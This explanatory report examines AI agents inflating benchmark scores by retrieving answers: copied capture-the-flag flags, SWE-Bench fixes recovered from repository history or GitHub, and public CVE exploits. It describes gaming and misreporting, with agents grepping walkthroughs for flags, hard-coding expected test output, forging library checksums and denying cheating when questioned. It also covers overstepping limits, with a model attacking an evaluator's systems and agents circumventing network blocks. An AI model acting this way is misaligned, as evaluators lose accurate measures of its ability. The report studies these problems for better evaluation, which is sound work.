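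Looked-up answers could explain most or all of the gain from search on MedMCQA, an older question set that examination websites and forums have copied widely. On MedXpertQA, search raised accuracy by 12 points, but the checker found that the agent had looked up the answer to fewer than 1% of questions. Most of that gain must have come from ordinary medical information or from leaks the checker missed. The checker caught 83.3% of human-labelled cases on Medbullets5op, so it would have to have been far worse on MedXpertQA for missed leaks to explain most of the gain.

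Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. That number seems to be the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its accuracy on the questions where no suspicious link turned up (20.8%). But the agent found the answer to only three of the 149 questions, which can add at most two points to its score. The same subtraction gives a negative result on MedQA and MedMCQA, as if contamination had lowered the scores, so the gap evidently reflects differences in question difficulty as well as leaks.

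The agent's intermediate answers are better evidence that it used what it found. On MedQA, its current answer was right 7.7% of the time just before it opened a page with the solution and 89.7% of the time just after. A turn without an answer counted as wrong, which exaggerates the jump. Sometimes the website listed the multiple-choice options in a different order, and the agent picked the wrong letter and corrected it a turn or two later, which shows that it was copying at first.

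Yet an agent can often find published answers and still score little higher than it would without them. Wang and colleagues gave the first 100 MedQA questions to Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, and for 60 of them it visited pages containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. A reviewer who discarded those 60 results would count only the other 40 questions as evidence of what Gemini knows, though it answered 97 of the 100 correctly without search.

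A third commercial agent, Valyu, had no leaks on MedQA, apparently because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed instead of the open web. Its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed articles. It's debatable how many of these cases count as contamination, since a doctor who looked up the relevant article would be doing the job properly. Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on benchmarks designed for search, such as BrowseComp. Agents taking such a test are supposed to find the answers online, but not in the benchmark's own answer key.

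### Copied flags in hacking tests

CAISI reviewed its stored transcripts of Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, for cases where models had looked up solutions online. A language model searched the transcripts, and people checked every successful case it reported. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 had used an online solution to solve a challenge, and one in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had done so. It found none for nine other models, including Anthropic's Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

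In one of these transcripts, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs of the challenge with the command curl, then used grep, a text-search command, to look for "HTB", the letters that mark a flag in this group of challenges. The search returned one matching string, which GPT-5 submitted on its next turn. It could do this without reading the walkthroughs' explanations of the attack.

GPT-5's three instances involve at most three of the 40 challenges, so they raised its score by at most 7.5 percentage points. The effect is smaller if GPT-5 also solved those challenges without copying in other attempts. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. It also gave the models different numbers of attempts, so finding three instances for GPT-5 and one for o3 is poor evidence that GPT-5 is more inclined to copy. Failed shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI checked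 for flag guessing tried it on at least one challenge, some in most of their attempts, and none guessed correctly.

In a larger and more recent count, Milner and colleagues ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from Cybench and three other benchmarks, and traced the origin of 1,056 recovered flags. Agents obtained 72.9% of them by executing an attack. They derived another 10.9% by reasoning without a visible attack, and human reviewers confirmed those derivations. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, mostly because the agent came across a flag that the challenge had left exposed (151 cases). Only 17 flags came from memory or an outside source. Reviewers traced nine of those to memory, and agents looked up the other eight, or 0.8% of the total.

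Requiring evidence of an executed attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. Very little of that reduction involved the web, and cutting off internet access would not have removed the exposed flags.

One of the looked-up flags came from a run by Claude Opus 4.8 on the Cybench web challenge *back_to_the_past*. The agent repeatedly failed to find the server's address and found no challenge running on the local network. It then went to the contest organisers' public code page, where a writeup gave the intended attack and the flag. The run counted as a success, although the agent never reached the target.

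Other agents have taken shortcuts when they couldn't solve a task as intended. In Milner and colleagues' runs, a DeepSeek agent that couldn't download the file it was meant to analyse called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. In a hacking task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. NIST's background material describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. These cases support the suspicion that agents turn to outside answers when they are stuck. If so, discarding such runs would overstate the agent's ability.

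### When the instructions call for a search

Some developers compare runs with and without web access. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the company tested its web-browsing research agent both ways, as part of trying to find the most the agent could do. But a gain from browsing could come from manuals or from writeups, and somebody has to read the transcripts to tell which.

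Lee and colleagues added a web search tool to D-CIPHER, an existing hacking agent. They ran the agent with and without the tool on 180 capture-the-flag challenges from contests held between 2017 and 2023, using three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and allowing up to three attempts at each challenge. The success rate was 12.59% without search and 24.07% with it. In the transcripts, they found 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied the flag in 63 of them and used a writeup in the other 8. In one blatant case, the agent found that the benchmark's makers distributed the benchmark as a software package, installed the package and printed the flag.

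The two percentages correspond to 68 and 130 solves out of 540 combinations of model and challenge. If each of the 71 cases was a separate solve, the agent with web access had 59 solves without cheating, fewer than the 68 by the agent without access. In that case, the entire improvement came from published solutions. However, the 71 cases may include several attempts at the same challenge. The agent probably also copied some flags that it could have recovered itself, so 59 is not an estimate of its unaided ability.

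Lee and colleagues' prompt instructed the agent to begin every plan with a web search and gave a search for "techniques and solutions" as the example. This is a fair way to test what search can do but a poor way to estimate how often an agent would search on its own. Milner and colleagues also used D-CIPHER, in its default configuration, and counted eight lookups among 1,056 flags. Their models were much stronger and many of their challenges were different, but the instruction to search first probably explains a good part of the gap between the two studies.

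Lookups also don't explain why scores on old challenges are so high. Lee and colleagues ran D-CIPHER and a second agent, both without the added search tool, in five live contests in 2025, before anyone had published solutions. The average success rate was 6.3%, against 14.4% on the old challenges. Memorised solutions could explain this gap, but so could difficulty, since the live contests were rated somewhat harder on average. When Lee and colleagues told D-CIPHER not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the assignment, it solved 35 of 360 combinations instead of 49. They take this drop as a sign of memorised solutions, but the instruction might also have discouraged the agent from using legitimate general security knowledge.

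A model that copies flags may still be able to solve the challenges itself. GPT-5 copied Cybench flags from writeups in CAISI's tests. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of the research group Palisade, entered the same model in elite live contests. In one of the hardest of the year, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and between teams ranked third and seventh in the world.

### Attempted cheating in AISI's tests

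AISI's July 2026 study examined attempted cheating by five models on AISI's own hacking tasks. A language model monitor read each run's reasoning and actions and labelled the attempts. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had identified. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can still miss cases.

According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat least often, in 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 most often, in 14.1% (67 of 475). The rates for the other models were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI saw no clear tendency for stronger models to cheat more or less often, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

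These percentages include attacks on systems outside the task, attempts to gain extra privileges and probing of the evaluation software, as well as searches for solutions. The OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while the Claude models tended to get around the restrictions of their test environment. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for solutions more than any other model in the study. Its overall rate was 12.6%, so the monitor caught it searching for solutions in at most that share of runs. A run could contain several kinds of cheating, so the rates for each kind may add up to more than the total.

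The rates are most useful for estimating the work involved in AISI's manual review. An evaluator with a thousand GPT-5.4 runs would expect about 140 to need a closer look, with little help from the model in finding them. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they didn't reliably admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Models that acknowledged the action often called it permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. This is plausible for web searches, because human players routinely look things up. The models' written reasoning was not much more informative. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

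### The flag and the method

An agent that submits a published flag has shown only that it can find a web page and recognise the right string. The flag is useless outside its contest, but the method in a writeup may also work on other systems with the same flaw, such as a company's server.

The challenge *back_to_the_past* was a website that had left its .git directory, which stores the history of its code, open to visitors. The solution in the writeup was to download the directory, look through the history, restore an earlier version and read the file that contained the flag. If Claude Opus 4.8 had been able to reach the target and had followed these steps, the run would have been evidence that it can carry out a known attack on a running system and deal with problems along the way. The run would not have shown whether it could find the exposed directory unaided, which is a large part of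 this challenge.

How much credit a borrowed method deserves also depends on the challenge. In *target_practice*, one of the challenges Lee and colleagues used, a program takes a number as input and runs the code at that memory address. The program contains a function that prints the flag, so the attacker only has to send the function's address. That address is the same in every copy of the program, so a writeup could include it. An agent that sent the published address would have attacked a live target but shown hardly more skill than one that copied the flag.

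D-CIPHER solved this challenge both with and without web search. With search, it looked up common types of challenge and read general guides to exploiting programs, then examined the file, found the function and sent its address. Without search, it found the same attack by examining the file. The run with search deserves as much credit as the one without.

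## Software fixes copied from repository history or the web

To check whether an agent that copied a software fix could have written one itself, testers can give it the same bug again and block access to the published fix. Several teams did this in 2026, mostly with SWE-Bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark whose public part has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. In the two best-documented cases, agents solved roughly seven in ten of the tasks on the retest.

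### How an old copy can hold a later fix

Most open-source projects use Git, a program that stores each saved change, or commit, with a link to the commit before it. Branches and tags are names that point to particular commits. Task builders set the files back to the last commit before the repair, but this deletes nothing. Other branches and tags still point to newer commits, whose links lead back through the repair. By default, the command git log lists only the commits that led up to the current one. With the option "--all", it lists everything that any branch or tag can reach, up to the day the builder copied the project. An agent that finds the repair there can print it with one more command.

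Adams and colleagues at Poolside published a transcript of an agent finding a fix in a repository's history. On a task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the agent searched the full history for the name "ensure_type", noticed recent commits on the same subject and printed the complete change. Jain gives an example in which Composer 2.5 had Git apply the later commit directly instead of typing out the fix.

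Users first reported the problem on the benchmarks' GitHub pages, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) lists three of their reports. In 2025, jacobkahn posted the earliest of these, *Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation*, about SWE-bench. The maintainers of SWE-bench then removed the later commits from its task images, the packaged environments in which agents work, and did further cleanup in early 2026. Evaluators who had already downloaded the older images, including Cursor, still had the leak.

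SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, had the same flaw. The user joe-needham reported it in 2025. The account ConnorBAdams, apparently the Connor Adams who wrote about the leak for Poolside, reported it again in 2026. Adams and colleagues also found the flaw in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's tasks. SWE-bench Multilingual had a milder form because its builders had removed other branches but left tags that could lead to the fix.

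When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, adopted the benchmark, it encountered both leaks. CAIS explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that agents with a command line could find fixes in the repository history or download the repaired code. It hid the history, blocked GitHub's addresses and published a patched version, but warned that the official images might still be vulnerable. Two SWE-Bench Pro scores from the same months may therefore come from different versions, one with these leaks and one without, and readers can't tell which from the benchmark's name alone.

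### From two cases to most of the passes

CAISI searched its own logs for this kind of copying after other users had reported the leak. It had run five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with internet access so that agents could install the packages they needed. In two of the roughly 2,490 logs (about 0.1%), it found that o3 had solved the task by reading a newer version of the code. In one example, o3 wrote that it would download the change from GitHub for "a lesson" and then fetched the current code of the function it was supposed to fix. Opus 4 opened some commits from after the bug, including one that changed the tests for the behaviour it was repairing, but CAISI found no run in which it read the accepted fix. The true rate could be close to the one Cursor found in 2026 only if CAISI missed many hundreds of cases.

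Cursor built an agent to audit transcripts and had it review 731 runs by Opus 4.8 on Max, the model's highest reasoning setting. That number matches one run per public SWE-Bench Pro task. The auditor saw the bug report and the full transcript but not whether the run had passed. It judged that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. By its count, Opus found the accepted change or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it nearly word for word in 57% of all runs, and took the fix from the repository history in 9%. Jain doesn't say how often Opus did both.

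In one run, the agent asked GitHub's public API which files a fix to the Apache Druid database had changed. The response to that request also includes the code changes themselves. Another agent found a copy of the benchmark that exposed both the hidden tests and the reference fix. A third obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the expected error message.

In a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a small program for processing data, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on its machine. The bug didn't appear because the task's builders had set up the machine after the bug was fixed. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and began to look for the solution. The search itself was sensible, since a programmer who couldn't reproduce a reported bug would probably also check for a newer version.

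Cursor's count depends on a language model's judgment, and Jain reports no comparison with human readers. A finding from Scale AI makes the count more believable. While repairing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that an unnamed frontier model had copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub to solve 351 of the 731 tasks (48%). Cursor's figure of 63% of successful runs is about 55% of all tasks, and it includes fixes from the repository history as well as from the web.

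### How many of the copied fixes the agent could have written

Cursor reran the same benchmark without the later history and with network access limited to package registries, the sites from which programmers install software libraries. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Jain reports this fall and the 63% but doesn't combine them. If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1%, the arithmetic is simple:

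- 87.1% of 731 tasks is about 637 passes, and 63% of those, or about 401, were retrieved.
- 73.0% of 731 is about 534 passes, so sealing cost Opus about 103.
- If every lost pass was a retrieved one, Opus solved 298 of the 401 copied tasks again, or 74%.

The assumption in the last step can't be badly wrong, because only 330 tasks lie outside the 401. Even if the sealed agent had solved all 330, it would have needed 204 of the copied tasks to reach 534. So if the auditor sorted the runs correctly, the agent solved at least half of the tasks on which it had earlier copied the fix.

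Scale AI's frontier model copied fixes from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved, and with GitHub blocked it still solved 237 of them (68%). Because Scale AI followed the copied tasks themselves, this figure doesn't depend on guessing which tasks lost their passes. It may still be somewhat high, because the block covered only GitHub, and Poolside's agents looked for fixes elsewhere once they couldn't reach GitHub.

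A net fall of 103 can result from larger changes in both directions, because an agent doesn't always get the same result when it repeats a task. Scale AI's comparison of scaffolds, the software that passes commands between the model and its environment, gives an idea of the size of this effect. GLM-5.3, an openly available model, solved 15 of 642 tasks only under one scaffold and 21 only under another, so the scores differed by six tasks although 36 results changed.

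Dan and colleagues also describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark. Its builders blocked leaks and compared results task by task. For one model, 186 passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. If 15 of Opus 4.8's earlier failures also became passes when Cursor sealed the test, the model lost about 118 earlier passes rather than 103, and the share of copied tasks it could solve again drops from 74% to 71%.

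Chance also pushes the estimate the other way. Agents may search for the fix mainly when a run is going badly. If so, the 236 passes without retrieval include some runs that happened to go well, and a few of those would fail on a second attempt, which would account for part of the loss. The true share for Opus 4.8 is therefore uncertain by several points in either direction, but only extreme assumptions would move it far from Scale AI's 68%.

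An agent might repair a given bug in three attempts out of four, so whether it succeeded in the one sealed run is partly luck. Neither number therefore neatly separates the tasks the agent can do from those it can't. The 68% is better understood as the model's average chance of repairing one of these bugs in a single attempt without the published fix. With several attempts at each bug, it would probably repair more of them at least once.

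Weaker agents gained more from the leak. When Cursor sealed the test, Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a net loss of about 151 of its 546 passes, or 28%. Opus 4.8 Max lost 16% of its passes. A copied fix works equally well whichever agent copies it, so a leak raises the scores of all agents that use it toward the same maximum, and the agents that would otherwise score lowest gain the most.

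### Tests that favour the copied fix

Agents may have failed some of the copied tasks on the second attempt for reasons other than a lack of skill. Benchmark tests sometimes check details that the instructions never mention. In a task from vuls, a program that scans computers for vulnerabilities, the hidden test expected the application name "Sample". The instructions gave agents no reason to remove the ending ".app", and two of the agents that Scale AI tested followed the instructions, reported "Sample.app" and failed. An agent that copied the developers' fix would have removed the ending without knowing that the test required it, and passed.

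Dan and colleagues found that such unstated requirements were the main defect in 141 of the 731 tasks, or 19%. With GitHub blocked, 32% of the copied tasks failed. The defect could therefore explain many of those failures, although nobody has published a comparison of the defective tasks with the failed ones. It wouldn't explain all of them, since many of the unstated details were minor and an agent might guess them.

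Scale AI's revised benchmark is a cleaner test. Engineers repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. To check each edited instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix had to solve the task from the text alone. Scale AI then ran agents that could connect only to the model itself, on repositories with no later commits in their history. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%). Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the eleven systems tested, solved 87.2%.

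Scale AI also ran Opus 5 with the network open, and 32 of its 642 runs contacted sites that host code. In 25 of these runs, it downloaded the project that the task came from. This material could have added very little to its score, because it solved 638 tasks without it, so counting or discarding looked-up answers makes almost no difference for this model on these tasks.

The improvement from Opus 4.8's 73.0% has several causes that the published numbers can't separate. Opus 5 is a newer model, and Scale AI had removed or repaired many tasks on which correct work used to fail. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions had been repaired. On 18 of them, every earlier agent configuration had failed, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. So some of the 27% of tasks that Opus 4.8 failed in Cursor's sealed test could probably have been passed only by luck.

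### What sealing leaves in and takes out

A model may remember a fix that it can no longer look up. The fixes in SWE-Bench Pro are older than the models that Scale AI tested, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol stops retrieval during the test but not memorisation during training. Agents may therefore have recalled the fixes for some of the copied tasks that they solved again.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models remember of SWE-bench Verified. Human experts divided each bug report into pieces and showed them to the model one at a time, from general to specific. The model couldn't see the code, the fix or the tests. After each reply, the experts checked whether it contained details of the real task that the prompt had not yet revealed. Every model recalled specific details of more than 65% of the tasks, and parts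 of the fix or the tests for more than 18%.

A model that knows a popular project well could infer the name of an affected file without having seen the fix, so the 18% is much better evidence of memorised answers than the 65%. Even a model that recalls a modified line may not have needed its memory to solve the task.

Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on code that looked unfamiliar. They rewrote the bug reports, renamed the projects' files and functions, reordered the code within files and rephrased the code near each bug without changing what it did. For example, Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The software translated the agents' commands back into the original names so they still ran. The share of tasks solved fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points for the four models tested, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Of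 the individual changes, renaming lowered the share most.

To check whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to bugs from after the models' release, which the models couldn't have seen in training. The pass rate held steady, although agents needed more steps and more text. The disguise therefore seems to have lowered the pass rate on older tasks by making them less familiar.

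However, a model can be familiar with a project without having memorised the answer. A programmer who has worked on Django for years also finds the right file faster than a newcomer, and employers value that. The 6 to 14 points are therefore an imperfect estimate of how much a sealed score on SWE-bench Verified overstates ability on unfamiliar code. The same correction might not apply to SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks come from different projects, or to larger models such as Opus.

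Sealing also takes away legitimate help. Adams and colleagues point out that programmers go to GitHub to read the source code of libraries their project depends on, and they didn't want to discourage agents from doing that. An agent that fails a sealed task may have needed a library's code rather than a copied fix. This effect seems to have been small for Opus 4.6. In Cursor's tests, sealing lowered its score by less than one point on both SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and that drop also includes any loss from blocking copied fixes. A model that relies more on searching could lose more.

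When the network was closed, some agents faked what they couldn't download. In three of Scale AI's tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash invented the checksums that the Go programming language uses to verify libraries, or altered the stored copies of the libraries. Opus 5 and Inkling, an openly available model, forged a version of a library. These runs all passed when Scale AI graded them in the environment where the agent had worked, and all failed when it applied only the agent's patch to a clean copy. A sealed pass can thus be false for a reason unrelated to retrieval. Cursor's post doesn't say whether its sealed runs were graded in a clean copy.

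### Whether stronger models retrieve more

Jain concludes that this behaviour is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models than in older ones. His main evidence is the gap between open and sealed scores. The table shows this gap on SWE-bench Multilingual, in percentage points, at each reasoning effort setting Cursor reports.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
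| Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.9 | – | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3.5 | 3.8 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | – |

The gap widens from one Opus model to the next, rising on SWE-Bench Pro from under one point for Opus 4.6 to 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max. Retrieval may have grown even faster than the gap, since a model that is better at programming has less to gain from a copied fix.

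The claim doesn't hold for other model families. Composer 2.5 trails Opus 4.6 on the sealed version of SWE-bench Multilingual, yet it had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro of any model in Cursor's study, at 20.7 points. GPT-5.5 had smaller gaps than Opus 4.8 at every setting that can be compared in the table, and it isn't an obviously weaker programmer. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 newly written tasks with no published fix to copy, it came first with 70%, compared with 54% for Opus 4.7. Datacurve, a startup that produces training data for coding models, released DeepSWE in May 2026.

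Datacurve also audited SWE-Bench Pro, and its findings for Opus 4.6 seem to contradict Cursor's. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen tasks and used a language model to judge the results. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each passed by copying the fix from the repository history in more than 12% of their runs. Such runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The judge found no such cases for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and a rate of about 1% for Gemini models.

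Datacurve's own account is less precise. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), one of the company's engineers, uses the same 25% and 18% for how often the models tried to recover the fix from the history, whether or not they succeeded, and doesn't say what the percentages are shares of. VentureBeat's version is more plausible because its figures are consistent with each other. With about 90 runs per model, 12% is 11 runs, which is 25% of 44 passes or 18% of 61, and those are reasonable totals for the two models. On this reading, Opus 4.6 had about as many copied passes as its successor but fewer passes overall, so its higher percentage doesn't mean that it copied more often.

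Opus 4.6 could have copied fixes often and still shown the small gap Cursor found, because the gap measures how much copying raised the score. CAIS's results also suggest that copying added little. With the repository history hidden and GitHub blocked, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% Anthropic reported. The comparison is rough because CAIS used its own scaffold, and changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5.4's score by about four points.

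However, if Opus 4.6 can repair about 55% of the bugs unaided and copied fixes for 12% of tasks regardless of their difficulty, sealing should lower its score by more than 5 points (45% of 12), but Cursor measured a loss of less than 1. The same calculation works well for Opus 4.8, which copied on about 55% of tasks and fails 27% when sealed. It predicts a loss of about 15 points, close to the 14.1 that Cursor found. Opus 4.6 must therefore have copied mostly fixes that it could have written, or copied less in Cursor's runs than in Datacurve's.

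Thirty tasks is a small sample, so one or two with easily found fixes could account for much of the 12%. The instructions could also have differed in ways that matter, as Jain notes that attempts to retrieve fixes increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Either way, Datacurve's audit weakens the argument that older models rarely copied. Opus 4.6 evidently copied quite often on at least some tasks, though this was barely visible in its score.

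Opus 5 doesn't fit a simple rule that each stronger model retrieves more. With the network open, only 5.0% of its runs on Scale AI's repaired tasks contacted a code host, while Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, found the fix on the web in 57% of Cursor's runs. These percentages don't isolate a change in the model, because Scale AI's clearer instructions may have given Opus 5 fewer reasons to search, and Scale AI's images held no later commits to hint that a fix existed. AISI's hacking tests also showed no clear trend with capability.

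Training explains more of the variation than model strength does, and two developers saw its effect in their own models. One weekend in 2026, Poolside was training its Laguna M.1 model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, when its score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% (probably meaning 20 points) to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the team suspected a shortcut and found that the agent was searching the repository history for fixes.

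Removing the later commits didn't stop agents from looking for existing fixes. They tried to download the projects again from GitHub, and when Poolside blocked GitHub, they looked in web archives, package registries and the code-hosting site Bitbucket. In one run, the agent tried to download version 4.3 of Astropy, an astronomy library, to read a function it had to repair. That command failed, as did some of the other attempts. Rewards presumably drove the search, since a copied fix passes the tests just as an original one does.

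The technical report on Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes the same development. The team knew about the leak and had removed the branches, tags and links to GitHub from its training tasks. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, agents increasingly tried to recover the missing history by reconnecting their copy of the project to GitHub or downloading the code again.

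Such a model also becomes a better programmer during training, so its skill and its attempts to look up fixes increase together. Someone who compared an early version with a late one might conclude that skill caused the copying, when the same reward encouraged both. A developer that penalised copied fixes during training could, in principle, produce a more skilled model that looks for them less often.

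## Exploiting known vulnerabilities with and without the published description

An agent that copies a published fix has almost nothing left to do, but an agent that looks up a security flaw often still has to do much of the work of exploiting it. Attacking a known flaw takes three steps: finding it, building an exploit, and running the exploit against a particular target. A CVE description helps mainly with finding the flaw, while a public exploit leaves little to do except run it against the target. Testers can measure how hard each step is by giving an agent more or less information about the same flaws and comparing the scores.

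### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

The best-known comparison is *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024), which tested GPT-4 on 15 flaws in open-source software, mostly web applications. Fourteen had CVE entries, and the other came from an academic paper on attacking databases. GPT-4 had a web browser, a command line, a search engine, a file editor and a tool for running code, and it got five attempts at a private copy of each target. With the CVE description, it exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once (86.7%), although only 40% of individual attempts succeeded. Without the description, it exploited one (7%). GPT-3.5 and eight openly available models exploited none even with the description, and two standard vulnerability scanners found nothing.

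Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, but another result from the same experiment makes this less certain. Without the published description, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but exploited only one of those five. With the description, it exploited 87% of the flaws. If the description had helped only by identifying the flaw, GPT-4 should have exploited most of the five it found on its own.

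Five flaws are very few, though, and chance could explain the result. GPT-4 may have identified each flaw in only one of its five attempts, which would leave a single opportunity to exploit it. At a success rate of 40% per attempt, one success or none in five such opportunities would happen about a third of the time. So there is only a hint that the description also helped with building the exploit. (The paper adds that GPT-4 found 55.6% of the flaws published after its training data ended, but no whole number out of the 11 such flaws gives that percentage.)

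### Public exploits a search away

Ten days after the paper appeared, Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, offered a different explanation of the 87%. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. Each is linked from the flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVEs. Because GPT-4 had a search engine, Rohlf thinks it probably retrieved and used these exploits. In his view that is valuable automation, but it doesn't demonstrate that GPT-4 can write an exploit.

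On this account, the description was useful mainly as a search term. When Fang and colleagues withheld it, GPT-4 apparently kept its search engine but no longer had a specific flaw to look up. The experiment may therefore have removed both the content of the description and the route to the exploit. The fall from 13 flaws to one can't show how much each mattered.

Eleven of the 15 flaws that Fang and colleagues tested became public after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 exploited nine of those, so it can't simply have remembered the attacks. The data are much less informative about whether it copied attacks from the web. Weaker models with the same kinds of tools scored zero, so having a public exploit within reach was evidently not enough. Some attacks also took a lot of work, including a successful one on a WordPress site that took GPT-4 100 steps, 70 of them spent navigating the site.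 And GPT-4 exploited at least two flaws for which Rohlf reports no public exploit, although one of them may be the database attack, which was the subject of an academic paper.

Other details support Rohlf. Fang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 failed on one flaw because its detailed description was in Chinese. Rohlf identifies the Chinese text as the security advisory, which contains a working example of the attack. So GPT-4 seems to have had access to more than the short CVE entry. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only a CVE description, it failed because the description omits a detail that the public exploits include. But he reports trying this on only one flaw, and he doesn't mention giving GPT-4 any tools it could have used to find the detail itself.

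Neither side published a run of the same agent with the same descriptions and no search engine, which would have settled the argument. Outsiders can't check the transcripts either, because Fang and colleagues released no code or outputs, and OpenAI had asked them to keep the prompts private. The 87% is a reasonable measure of how often GPT-4 could attack a known flaw with web access, but it doesn't show how many of the exploits GPT-4 wrote itself.

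The study's cost estimate has the same ambiguity. Fang and colleagues put the cost of a successful exploit at $8.80 with GPT-4 and $25 with a human expert, assuming the expert earns $50 an hour and needs half an hour. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from public reports, which would cost $250 at the same rate. Half an hour seems closer to the time needed to run an existing exploit.

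### CVE-Bench and its two settings

GPT-4 had trouble finding flaws partly because of how Fang and colleagues had built the agent, which usually settled on one type of attack and never tried another. In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) replaced the single agent with a team. On 14 real flaws, the team did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agent designs.

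The laboratory then built a larger test with both conditions. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) reproduces 40 web application flaws rated critical and published between May and mid-June 2024. In the zero-day setting, the agent gets the application's address and a list of eight acceptable outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator. The one-day setting adds the CVE description.

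These descriptions are short and general. One describes a WordPress plugin for online courses that fails to check permissions in several functions, so strangers can change or delete data, but it doesn't name the functions. Zhu and colleagues found the vulnerable page by reading the developers' patch, and they needed 5 to 24 hours per flaw to set up the application and reproduce the attack. An agent with the description knows what kind of mistake to look for, but it still has to find the page and work out a request that exploits the mistake.

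Zhu and colleagues tested three agent programs running GPT-4o, with five attempts per task. Their paper reports the results inconsistently. The introduction gives 13% as the best score in the one-day setting, while the results section gives 13% for the zero-day setting and 25% for the one-day setting. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which collected published scores on the benchmark, lists the original results as 10% without the description and 12.5% with it. The description therefore helped with between one and five of the 40 tasks, depending on which figures are correct.

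By any of these figures, agents failed at least three quarters of the tasks even when they had the description, whereas GPT-4 failed only two of Fang and colleagues' 15. Rohlf's explanation would fit this difference, since the earlier flaws were simple and most had an exploit one link away. However, the CVE-Bench flaws were also more severe on average, and the two studies used different agents and judged success differently.

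AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, succeeded more often without the description, which seems to have hindered it. Zhu and colleagues found in AutoGPT's logs that it sometimes broke into an application through an easier flaw than the one described. In a payroll system, for example, it ignored the flaw that the task was about and got in through the login form.

Faulty grading also affected the early scores. Fan and colleagues cite an audit of the first version, which found that one check accepted attacks that had never run and that this could overstate agents' performance by 32.5%. Another check let agents contact a server directly instead of making the vulnerable application do it. Fixing that check lowered reported success rates by 10%. The current version, 2.1, corrects both.

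### CyberGym's four levels of help

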